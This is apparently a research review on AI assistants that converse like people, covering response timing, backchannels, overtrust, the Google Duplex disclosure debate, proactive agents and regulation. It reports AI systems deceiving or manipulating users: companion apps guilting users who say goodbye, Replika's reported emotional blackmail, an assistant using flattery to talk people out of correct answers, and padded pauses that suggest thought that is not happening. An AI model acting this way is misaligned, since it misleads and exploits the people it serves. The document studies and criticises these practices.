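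People are often polite to someone whose word they doubt, so politeness toward a machine doesn't establish overtrust. The thesis also needs evidence that cues such as a quick reply or a well-placed "mhmm" make people more inclined to believe what the machine tells them.

Reeves and Porcheron (2022), in *Conversational AI*, reject the idea that people use these systems mindlessly. They analyse recordings of households using an Amazon Echo. At one family dinner, Susan asks the others how to tell Alexa that she has bought some of the things on her shopping list. The Echo detects its name and reads out the list, and somebody laughs. Susan then tells the device that she has bought everything, it reads the list again, and Carl suggests a command that might work.

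The family understood that Susan's first question was for them, but the Echo processed it as a request. Reeves and Porcheron conclude that people continually manage these devices, choosing their words to get a response or avoid one. The card players did much the same when they whispered to keep ChatGPT from answering.

This is good evidence that people don't simply mistake an assistant for another person, but weaker evidence about overtrust, because someone can manage a device skilfully and still believe a false answer. The Echo's mistakes also kept reminding the family that it was a device. Reeves and Porcheron doubt that better technology would change their conclusion, but an assistant that needs less managing would give people fewer reminders.

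*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested whether human-like design raises trust. First, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with a chatbot for about four minutes. Asked what had made it seem human or not, 32.1% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24.4% how well it understood their point of view, and 22.5% its response speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Timing therefore seems to affect whether a system comes across as human.

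The researchers then gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of the chatbot. Some versions had a name, an informal tone, emojis and human-like variation in response speed. Some were warmer and asked friendly follow-up questions. A chatbot with all these features scored about 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the plainest version on a five-point scale, but the increase was clear only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

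The researchers measured trust with survey questions and a game in which participants had money at stake. They found that features that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another. Because they varied response speed together with the name, tone and emojis, the experiment cannot show the effect of speed alone.

If the effects depend on culture, most existing research is weak evidence about people worldwide. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) covered 117 papers. Of the 85 with human participants, 94% drew them entirely or mostly from North America and Europe.

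### Experiments on timing

Few experiments vary timing and keep everything else the same, and those that do have mostly measured people's impressions.

In typed chat, a slower reply can seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 Americans used a chatbot for writing and advice tasks. It began each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after a 2-second wait and about 6.1 after the longer waits. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. But trust ratings did not differ significantly, and the experiment did not test whether people would accept a wrong answer.

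Spoken conversation gave the opposite result. Maslych, Katebi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, had 54 people talk to characters such as a hotel receptionist in virtual reality. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the characters did nothing during the wait, people rated the slowest as less competent and less engaging than the fastest. A thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see…" made the longer waits seem shorter, but did not significantly improve ratings of competence.

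The two results are compatible. A nine-second wait seems reasonable for a written draft, but 6.5 seconds of silence from a receptionist is very awkward. Neither experiment tested delays under 1.5 seconds, so they don't show what happens when an assistant replies almost as quickly as a person.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested whether pauses change how much people rely on an AI adviser. When people's trust in the adviser had risen above 8 out of 10, they had to wait ten seconds between seeing its recommendation and making their decision, which reduced overreliance. When their trust was below 5, the researchers displayed "AI is thinking…" for ten seconds before the recommendation appeared, but this did not make people more willing to accept good advice. The pause after the recommendation gave people time to think, which a fast-moving conversation might take away, though the experiment did not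 test the rhythm of a conversation.

#### Backchannels

Backchannels made no significant difference to rapport, empathy or engagement in *TANDE* (Gedeus, Good and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 36 young adults talked about stressful experiences with three versions of an animated character. One stood still while listening, one nodded, and one nodded and said "mhm". Fourteen people preferred the version that only nodded, 12 the still one, and eight the one that also said "mhm". Some liked the sound, but one person felt they were "constantly getting cut off".

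The character produced its signals about every seven seconds on average while the user was talking, regardless of what the user said. Signals timed to fit the user's speech might have worked better. The researchers did not measure trust, and the sessions lasted only about seven and a half minutes.

An earlier experiment, *Alexa as an Active Listener* (Cho, Motalebi and colleagues, 2022), shows that backchannels such as "hm", "go on" and "I see" can lead people to credit an assistant with abilities it lacks. Forty people answered personal questions from an Amazon smart speaker, and for half of them it gave backchannels at preset intervals. The app could not detect or understand anything they said during this time, yet people rated this version a better listener, at 3.91 out of 10 against 2.56. One participant thought it was responding to what they said "like it was a real person". However,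 both scores were low, and the backchannels also made the speaker more irritating.

#### Interruptions and initiative

There is even less evidence about interruptions. Viewers of the Tetris videos thought a more human way of interrupting was worse, but the voice only asked questions, so viewers did not have to decide whether to believe it.

The closest experiment on assistants that take the initiative is Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues' *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025), which tested a robot waiter. One version began by explaining what it could do and warning that it might misunderstand people. Among the 113 participants in the analysis, those who met this version enjoyed the conversation more (3.93 out of 5) than those who met a version without the explanation (3.34). Their trust in the robot's performance was not significantly higher. The robot spoke first in every condition, so the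 experiment tested only what it volunteered, not whether it should speak unprompted.

*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that the 24 people in its main analysis gave higher trust ratings to a robot with a "responsive" way of interacting than to a control version. These ratings were of the robot itself, and they don't show that people trusted it too much, because a more responsive partner may deserve more trust.

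None of these experiments tested whether changing the gaps between spoken turns, the backchannels or the interruptions led people to accept more wrong answers. Human-like timing might cause overtrust, but these experiments provide no direct evidence that it does.

### Following wrong advice

The evidence is stronger for wording. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot told some participants it was the Anopheles mosquito. Participants were free to check the answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

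Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style than when it had a neutral one, even though they could check the answers. This is the effect in the 100-answer example, although here the warmth of written text caused it. Some participants checked everything and others checked nothing, and this depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the particular answer. Those who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used an ordinary web search did not.

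Conversation itself can also be persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed some of them with an AI assistant by text. In the third experiment, with 420 people, the assistant was either right about the first four questions it discussed or wrong about all four. It then argued for the wrong answer to a final question, which the participant had already got right. Participants' confidence in those correct answers averaged 95%. Some people had a full conversation, while others saw only a one-line hint giving the supposedly correct answer. Half the groups learned the right answer after each question. The table shows how often people gave up their correct answer to the final question.

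| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, the assistant succeeded 42% of the time in conversation and 17% with a hint. People who received feedback learned to distrust a bad assistant, but became much more vulnerable to one that had been reliable until then. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. Trust tended to start high and fall when people saw evidence of mistakes, although the researchers had expected it to build gradually.

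In everyday use, people find out whether an assistant was right much sooner in some cases than in others. A cook finds out the same evening whether it gave the right oven temperature, but someone who gets bad advice about a pension may not find out for decades.

These results do not show that people gave in because the conversation felt human. The hint offered no reasons, so the difference between it and the assistant may be due to the assistant's arguments. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. If people trusted advisers mainly for resembling a person, they should have trusted the human advisers more. The AI advisers may have argued more skilfully, or participants may have expected a machine to know more. But flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success, so social influence probably played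 some part.

### A four-week trial of voice chatbots

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

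After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, the researchers found slightly better results for voice than for text:

| Difference from text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |

These differences are small, and they contradict the expectation that a more human-like channel makes people more dependent. They faded with heavier use. Among people who spent longer with the chatbot each day, those with the neutral voice socialised less with other people and showed more signs of problematic use than text users did.

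Heavy users in general ended the trial lonelier and more dependent. The researchers did not assign people to heavy use, though, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group that used no chatbot, so it cannot show that ChatGPT caused the drop.

Adjusting for time may also understate any harm from voice. People used the text version for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 and the engaging voice for 6.16. If longer conversations are harmful, holding time constant leaves out any harm a voice does by keeping people talking.

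People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers measured trust only at the end and did not vary it, so dependence may have increased trust rather than the reverse. They also did not test whether people accepted wrong answers. The two voices differed in what they said as well as how they sounded, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of tone, let alone timing. The trial also took place before OpenAI released GPT-Live, its full-duplex model.

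### GPT-Live's emotional reliance scores

Before releasing GPT-Live, OpenAI tested how it responded to users who might become emotionally reliant on it, and compared it with Advanced Voice Mode. One set of prompts came from real conversations that users had agreed to share. The other set was synthetic speech, converted from text based on OpenAI's safety policies. Higher scores are better.

| Prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
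|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult real prompts | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Difficult synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The main model's fall from 0.88 to 0.82 on real prompts was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Both versions improved considerably on synthetic prompts. OpenAI says that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories and include persistent attempts to steer the model towards unsafe replies. A model may therefore have learned to handle clear test cases without doing better in long, messy conversations.

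OpenAI built the test of real prompts around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode had not yet responded ideally. This should, if anything, have favoured the newer model, which makes the lack of improvement a little more worrying. It also means the scores don't show how often either model gives a poor reply in ordinary use.

These scores grade the model's replies, not users' trust. If a lonely user says that nobody else understands them, a good reply might sympathise and encourage them to call a friend. A model could respond like this every time and still be so pleasant to talk to that the user never makes the call. Testing for this would require following users over time, as Fang and colleagues did. During development, OpenAI's testers looked for problems with emotional reliance, and the company made those problems a priority for further safety work.

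### Trust and private information

The evidence on whether trust leads people to tell an assistant more about themselves is mixed. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, backchannels did not make people talk longer or use more words, but they did increase the share of words expressing negative emotions from 0.40% to 0.70%. This may mean people revealed more about their troubles, though a few of those words could have come from irritation with the speaker.

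Participants in the four-week trial disclosed more about themselves in text than in speech, as scored by an AI model. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private, especially when other people are nearby. Users of the engaging voice revealed more facts and thoughts than users of the neutral voice, but expressed their feelings about as much. An expressive voice may therefore encourage some disclosure.

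People may also confide in a machine because it isn't human. One participant in the Alexa experiment felt more comfortable because "Alexa is not a person, it's anonymous". A machine may well feel less judgmental than a friend, but an ordinary Echo isn't anonymous, since it sends requests to a company that knows whose account they came from. That participant's trust came more from a false idea of where the words might go than from the device seeming human.

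Telling an assistant something personal is evidence of overtrust only if the person misunderstands the risk, just as accepting its answer is only if the answer is wrong. Someone who knows that a company will store the conversation may still decide that talking about a bereavement is worth the risk. A good experiment would vary how human an assistant seems, record what people tell it, and then ask them who they think can read what they said. Neither the Alexa experiment nor the four-week trial did this.

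With ambient listening, trusting an assistant can compromise people's privacy even if they tell it nothing, because a household that trusts the device may leave it on all day.

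## Arguments for and against assistants that converse like people

Supporters of assistants that talk like people say they are easier to use and work with. Opponents say that people don't want them, that imitating a person is dishonest, or that it gives machines and their makers too much influence over what people do. Some of these objections could apply even to an assistant that never misled anyone about a fact.

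### The case for imitation

The simplest argument has two premises:

1. People already know how to converse.
2. A tool is better if people can use it with skills they already have.

Leviathan and Matias (2018) argued in *Google Duplex* that Google's system for telephoning businesses to book appointments should converse as people do. They complained that automated phone systems make callers adjust to the machine, and wanted people to be able to speak to Duplex as they would to anyone else.

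A fluent voice can also raise expectations that the system cannot meet. Duplex could handle only a few narrow tasks, and in early testing it passed about one call in five to a human operator. People would have known to keep things simple if the voice had sounded stilted. This objection is weaker now that assistants can discuss almost anything, though they still have trouble with interruptions and with several people talking at once.

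Thinking Machines makes a different argument, about work that people and AI do together:

1. In most real work, people cannot say at the start everything they want, so they have to clarify and correct as they go.
2. A turn-based model takes in nothing new while it is producing an answer, and cannot react to a user who is still speaking.
3. Much of what people know therefore reaches the model late or not at all, and they drop out of work that still needs them.

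The company concludes that AI should listen, watch and respond continuously, as a colleague does. It compares using AI today to settling a crucial disagreement by email. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it also argues that users have learned to write their questions like emails and save up their thoughts.

This is a good argument for continuous exchange, but a weaker one for human manners. A model could stop the instant a user objects, yet speak in a flat voice and never say "mhmm". The company's published tests measure how quickly and how well its model responds, but don't compare what people achieve with it and with a turn-based model.

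Supporters can also argue that assistants that converse like people are more accessible. Speech helps people who cannot use a screen, especially if they don't have to learn special commands. Leviathan and Matias add that Duplex could make calls for people who have impaired hearing or don't speak the local language. But human-like timing can work poorly for people who stutter, and adjustable timing may suit them better.

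### What 17 people wanted from an agent

Clark, Pantidi and colleagues (2019), in *What Makes a Good Conversation?*, interviewed 17 students and staff from a university for about 40 minutes each. They asked what mattered in conversations with friends, acquaintances and strangers, and wrote down the qualities each person named. Then they asked about the same qualities in conversations with a machine. Participants still valued them, but gave them much more practical meanings:

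| Quality | Between people | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | An understanding that both people build | The agent remembers the user's preferences |
| Trust | Being able to share something personal | Security, and knowing who can access the data |
| Listening | Attention and interest | Accurate speech recognition |
| Humour | A basic part of good conversation | A novelty |

One participant said they would be "quite upset" to find common ground with a computer. Another compared an assistant to a hammer and saw no reason to want a tool to be vulnerable or intimate. Participants saw problems with befriending something they could give orders to. One thought people would throw out a machine that had the right to refuse.

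The interviews suggest an argument against imitating human conversation. People converse largely to build relationships, they don't want relationships with machines, and so makers should concentrate on making assistants useful. The claim that people don't want relationships with machines rests on a small group of participants who were comfortable with technology. They knew assistants such as Siri, which at the time offered little beyond short, practical exchanges, and they did not try an agent during the study. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this probably shaped the participants' answers. Participants also made an exception for people who are isolated or have mental health problems, although they were mostly talking about other people's needs.

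The first premise is too broad, because some conversational habits have little to do with friendship. A shop assistant who says "mhmm" while a customer describes a broken tap is not trying to befriend the customer. Clark and colleagues suggest treating talk with agents as a new genre with its own rules, perhaps starting from how people talk to strangers or at a front desk. An agent designed this way could still use the habits that keep a conversation orderly.

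### Google Duplex and the charge of deception

In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex calling a hair salon and a restaurant. In the salon call, Duplex says "um" before giving a date. When the receptionist asks it to wait a moment, it answers "Mm-hmm".

The people who answered Duplex's calls in Google's demonstration apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called the demonstration "horrifying". She objected that Duplex did not disclose that it was a bot and used hesitations to deceive the person on the line. Within days, Google promised to build in disclosure.

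Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, from August 2018, reports that Duplex had begun to open its calls with "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant". It then said that "this automated call will be recorded", but gave the recording notice only in states that required one. If Google left out that whole sentence elsewhere, receptionists there didn't hear the word "automated", and a busy one might have thought "Google Assistant" was a person's job title.

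Suppose the disclosure is perfectly clear. Does the "um" still deceive? The original charge depended on three premises:

1. People take an "um" as a sign that they are talking to a person.
2. Google added it on purpose.
3. Nobody has told the listener that the caller is a machine.

Clear disclosure removes the third premise, and *Scientific American* concluded that there was no longer any concern about deception. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, disagree. They propose four levels:

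| Level | How the system presents itself | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no claim to be like a person | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| 1 | Has human-like features but reminds people that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" |
| 2 | Implies that it has aims of its own | A fitness coach that says "I believe in you!" |
| 3 | Claims feelings or a lasting self | "I will miss you if you die" |

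Babel and colleagues count Level 1 as deception because people automatically attribute human qualities to machines, even when they know the machines lack them. But they don't think all deception is wrong, and they recommend Level 1 as the standard for most uses.

Calling Level 1 deception stretches the word. Somebody who knows that the caller is a machine, and feels a little more at ease because it says "um", has not formed a false belief about what it is. The hesitation could still create a false belief about what the machine is *doing*. Leviathan and Matias describe several ways in which Duplex hesitated:

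- It said "hmm" or "uh" while it was still processing, which told the listener something true.
- When it had to answer quickly with less reliable software, it usually sounded more hesitant. This was also fair warning.
- It added similar sounds where it joined very different pieces of recorded speech, which told the listener nothing about its processing.
- It sometimes waited longer than necessary before answering a complicated sentence, because this felt more natural.

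The extra wait is the most questionable, because it can suggest careful thought that is not taking place. In one typed-chat experiment, people rated slower replies as more thoughtful. The false impression hardly matters when an assistant is booking a haircut, but it would matter more if a medical assistant paused to make routine advice seem considered.

Google kept the hesitations after adding disclosure because a plainly digital voice had led to "a lot of hangups", according to Scott Huffman, a vice president of engineering. That does not explain why people hung up. A more natural voice was an improvement if people had found the digital one hard to follow. But if they did not want to deal with a machine, the human-like voice may have reduced hangups by making the disclosure easier to overlook. Google could have tested this by asking people afterwards what they thought they had been talking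 to.

Not everyone thinks assistants need to disclose that they are machines. In *Listening to the Voices* (2024), one researcher said that a conversational system "should announce it's a machine", while a practitioner thought people could easily tell the difference anyway. The practitioner's view looks optimistic after the Duplex calls, and voices have improved since. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) cites guidance in which a Google research group warned, the year after the Duplex demonstration, that people who mistake an AI for a human may reveal more to it or rely on it too much.

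### Which kind of signal is "mhmm"?

Some signals coordinate a conversation, while others imply attention or feeling. A listener who says "go on" is mainly giving up a chance to speak, so a machine that says it and then waits has done what the phrase implies. "How awful" expresses a reaction to what was said, which makes it harder to justify if the machine has no such reaction.

Goodwin (1986), in *Between and within*, found that speakers tend to talk over a listener's "uh huh" but wait for an "oh wow" to finish. In one recording, Hyla is telling Nancy a story. Nancy says "uh huh" as one part of the story ends, and Hyla starts the next part before Nancy has finished saying it. When Nancy says "oh wow", Hyla draws a breath and resumes only once Nancy has finished. Goodwin calls "uh huh" a "continuer" because it treats what has been said as leading to more. "Oh wow" is an "assessment" of something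 in particular, so speakers let it finish before they move on.

By this test, "mhmm" is mostly a coordinating signal, but it can also serve other purposes. *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (2025), a study of people who use communication aids, cites a list of six functions for backchannels: continuing, understanding, support and empathy, agreement, emotion, and small additions. Tone and setting help determine which one a listener hears. A brisk "mhmm" during a restaurant order means little more than "carry on", but a soft one after "my father died in March" sounds like sympathy.

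Even a brisk "mm hmm" implies that somebody is listening. In *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement*, Schegloff (1982) points out that a listener who makes such a sound at best *claims* attention or understanding, without demonstrating it. People often make this claim falsely, for instance when they say "mhmm" while reading a message on their phone.

That suggests a machine's "mhmm" is honest if the system is processing the speech and will take it into account. The Alexa app that produced backchannels at preset intervals failed this standard. A full-duplex model can meet it because it processes the user's words while making the sound.

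*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 full-duplex models would backchannel when the situation called for it, and used another AI model to judge whether their later behaviour fitted the signal. For example, a model that expresses uncertainty should go on to ask a relevant question. Thirteen of the models each produced a suitable backchannel in at most 6.2% of cases. Raon-SpeechChat, which was trained specifically to backchannel, did so in 31% of cases, but its later behaviour fitted the signal in only 43.5% of those.

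The other follow-through scores rest on very few examples. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 100%, apparently based on a single backchannel. The Raon result is more informative, and it suggests that developers can teach a model to sound attentive before they can make it use what the user says. The tests did not include Thinking Machines' model or GPT-Live.

### Who may steer an activity

An assistant that speaks unprompted can interrupt people and also change what they are doing. Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) explore this in *(Computer) Vision in Action* by comparing two attempts to find a stain on a blanket.

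Laura, a blind woman in Denmark, had spilled liquid on her bed. She pointed her phone's camera at the blanket and asked ChatGPT's voice mode for help. ChatGPT said the area looked clean and that she was "good to go". Laura moved the camera, asked "what about here?" and held the phone still while she waited for an answer. This happened four times. ChatGPT never suggested a better angle or spoke up when the view changed, and they did not find the stain.

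Laura then used Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video call. The volunteer, whom the researchers call Morgan, reacted to what the camera showed. When Laura's hand appeared, Morgan said "feel around", then broke off to ask her to back up. Morgan had her touch the camera and put her hand on the bed directly beneath it, so they both knew where the camera was pointing. "Now move your hand to the right," Morgan said, and then, "right there". Laura scratched at the spot, and Morgan confirmed it was the stain.

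The researchers conclude that a voice agent will not match a human helper at such tasks until it can respond to what it sees without waiting for a question. They then ask whether it *should*. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. To point something out is to treat it as worth attending to.
2. Whoever keeps pointing things out shapes what the activity is about.
3. People accept this from a human helper, but have not settled whether a machine is entitled to do the same.

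People therefore have to decide who may steer the interaction, as well as whether a remark is helpful and well timed. This matters especially for blind users, who have fewer ways to check or resist an assistant's description of their surroundings.

However, an assistant that speaks only when asked can also steer its user. ChatGPT never took the initiative with Laura, but each time it told her that she was good to go, it nudged her towards giving up, which was the wrong outcome.

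It also matters whose goal a remark serves. Laura had asked for help finding a stain, so "move your hand to the right" served a goal she had chosen. If an assistant had added that her bedroom was untidy, it would have introduced a goal of its own. A user can reasonably let the machine direct how she pursues her goal for a few minutes without giving it general permission to comment on her home. But if the camera showed mould beside the pillow, many people would want to know, even though they had asked only about a stain.

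Rudaz and colleagues leave the ethical question open. They closely analyze two short episodes with one participant, who already used Be My Eyes regularly, and a different agent might have given better instructions. This is too little evidence to estimate how often human helpers do better, but the comparison is useful because it identifies specific things that Morgan did and ChatGPT did not.

Participants at a 2026 workshop on proactive agents argued that initiative should be well timed, open about its reasons, easy to challenge and in line with the user's goals. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, suggest some ways to achieve this:

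- A "why now" explanation tells the user what prompted a remark.
- An interruption budget limits how many remarks an assistant can make.
- A permission ladder could let it make suggestions freely but require approval for anything with larger consequences.

These are research proposals, and some would conflict in speech. An assistant that explained every interruption aloud would make each one longer, so it should probably explain itself only when asked.

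### Initiative that serves the maker

Horvitz's rule for deciding when to speak counts only the benefit and cost to the user. A company may also gain from the conversation itself, because a longer chat can lead to a subscription or keep somebody from leaving for a competitor. Let M be the value that the company places on getting the user's attention, whether or not the user wanted the message. If the company adds M to the benefit of speaking, its assistant will speak when

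pB + M > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > (C − M)/(B + C).

If B is 4 and C is 6, the threshold without M is 60%. If M is 3, the threshold falls to 30%, so the assistant will speak even when the user probably doesn't want it to. If M is more than 6, the assistant will always speak. The user cannot see M, and the message may sound just as friendly in every case.

Companion apps, which offer conversation and emotional support, have strong reasons to give M a high value. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training customisable chatbots to message users first. Meta said a bot would message first only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had sent at least five messages, and would stop if the user ignored its first follow-up. These limits resemble an interruption budget, but Meta sets them and can change them.

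There is better evidence about apps that resist goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In about four in ten cases, the app answered with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or replying as though they could not leave. One app, Flourish, never did this, so companion apps don't have to use these tactics.

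The researchers then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also carried risks for the companies, since some replies, especially needy or coercive ones, made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

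The figure of 14 is the largest effect, and it is measured against very little activity, because most people stop typing soon after they say goodbye. The experiments do not measure what happens when an app opens a conversation, or whether people who depend on a companion react differently. They do show that a company can lengthen conversations without making them more enjoyable, so time spent is a poor measure of whether users welcome an assistant's initiative.

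Defenders of companion apps can rightly reply that a lonely person may be glad of a message and that friends also say "don't go yet", but a friend usually wants the company. A chatbot that claims to feel abandoned is at Level 3 in the scheme by Babel and colleagues. They also cite reports that the companion app Replika used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and sell them upgrades. Telling users that Replika is software does not remove the objection to such claims, because they may know this and still find it hard to close the app.

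### When silence does harm

A ban on unprompted speech would stop manipulative messages, but it would also stop warnings. An assistant should not wait out of politeness if it detects that a pan is on fire or that its user is about to take a double dose of medication.

Current systems seem more likely to miss a warning than to give too many. Dong and colleagues tested ten models in situations that called for an interruption, including dangers at home and while driving. The four commercial systems started speaking in at most 8.8% of cases. Moshi did so in 67.5%, but it never said what the situation required. In Peng and colleagues' experiment with monologues, models also rarely warned speakers who were about to do something dangerous.

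The argument for letting assistants speak first to give warnings does not justify other unprompted messages, however. A company could describe almost any message as concern for the user's welfare, including "you haven't talked to me for three days". A workable rule might let an assistant interrupt by default about a specific, imminent physical danger and require the user's permission for everything else. The household should still decide whether that protection is worth the constant listening it requires.

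Babel and colleagues suggest that an emergency might justify a false claim of feeling, and give the extreme example of telling a suicidal person "I will miss you". They offer no evidence that this works better than an honest alternative. An assistant could urge the person to stay on the line and connect them to a crisis service without pretending to have feelings. If it claimed to care and the person later realised that it could not, they might be less willing to trust the next offer of help.

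### Openly machine-like assistants

Designers could keep the useful parts of conversation and give them a form that nobody would mistake for a person. A soft tone could replace "mhmm", and a moving light could show that the system is still processing. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Conversation needs signals that show who is speaking, who is listening and who wants to speak.
2. People can learn signals that don't sound human, as they have with telephone ringtones and dial tones.
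3. Such signals are less likely to suggest sympathy or friendship.

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose that all talking AI systems pass their speech through a ring modulator, an effect long used for robot voices in film and television. The words would stay clear, and someone who joined a call too late to hear an opening announcement would still know at once that a machine was speaking. But a fraudster could leave the effect out, and people who had come to rely on it might then be easier to fool.

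Tests of machine-like conventions have had mixed results. The hang-ups Google reported count against a plainly digital voice, at least for calls the other person did not expect. But viewers of the Tetris videos preferred a voice that interrupted in a fixed way to one that imitated human tact, and people found the Jarvis agent less intrusive when it raised a hand before speaking. None of these tests compared a tone with a "mhmm" while keeping everything else the same. That experiment would be fairly easy to run and could measure both how smoothly people talk and what they believe about the machine.

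Talking to assistants in a machine-like way raises moral problems too. In *Alexa, define empowerment*, Kudina and Coeckelbergh argue that wake-word assistants, many of which have female voices, invite curt commands suited to a digital butler. A household that barks orders at "Alexa" all day may be practising a way of speaking that it would not want its children to use with people. The paper's interviews with eight users don't establish that this happens. Still, the concern is a reason to give assistants a voice that is neither human nor servile, and to have them accept polite requests as readily as commands.

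A light is no use to Laura, and a beep every few seconds could be more irritating than a murmur. New users would also have to learn what each sound meant, which loses some of the advantage of ordinary conversation. The best compromise may be an assistant that speaks in normal sentences, stops when somebody interrupts, and uses a brief signal to show that it is still listening, but does not claim to be moved, lonely or fond of anyone.

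### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly concentrated on telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Some have also begun to regulate companions. The main duties differ considerably:

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California's SB 243 | China's draft measures of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that interacts directly with people | Companion chatbots | AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally |
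| Disclosure | Required unless it is obvious that the system is AI | Required if a reasonable person could believe the chatbot is human | Required prominently |
| Reminders | None after the first notice | At least every three hours for users known to be minors, with a suggestion to take a break | After two hours of continuous use |
| Users at risk of suicide | Not covered by this article | Operators need a protocol that includes referral to crisis services | A person must take over the conversation |
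| Leaving | Not covered by this article | No specific duty | Providers must offer an easy exit and must not obstruct it |

The EU Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its disclosure duty. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Disclosure is unnecessary if a reasonably well-informed, observant person would find it obvious in the circumstances that they were dealing with an AI. A cartoon robot on a website might pass this test, but a Duplex call without an introduction almost certainly would not. The duty would not restrict Duplex's use of "um" and "mm-hmm" after a clear introduction.

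Article 5 of the Act separately bans AI that uses purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that made a user feel guilty for leaving might fall under this ban, but somebody would have to show such harm, and ten more minutes of unwanted chat would probably not be enough.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The law exempts a stand-alone voice-activated speaker that doesn't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce replies likely to provoke an emotional response. An ordinary smart speaker is therefore exempt, but one that remembers its user, asks about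 their day and sounds hurt when they leave could lose the exemption.

The Chinese draft comes closest to addressing the problem that De Freitas and colleagues found. It would require a companion service to stop when the user asks to leave, and forbid providers from making emotional dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. A regulator could check the exit rule quite easily by saying goodbye and seeing what the app does. It would be much harder to prove what a company intended when it decided to have its chatbot send the first message.
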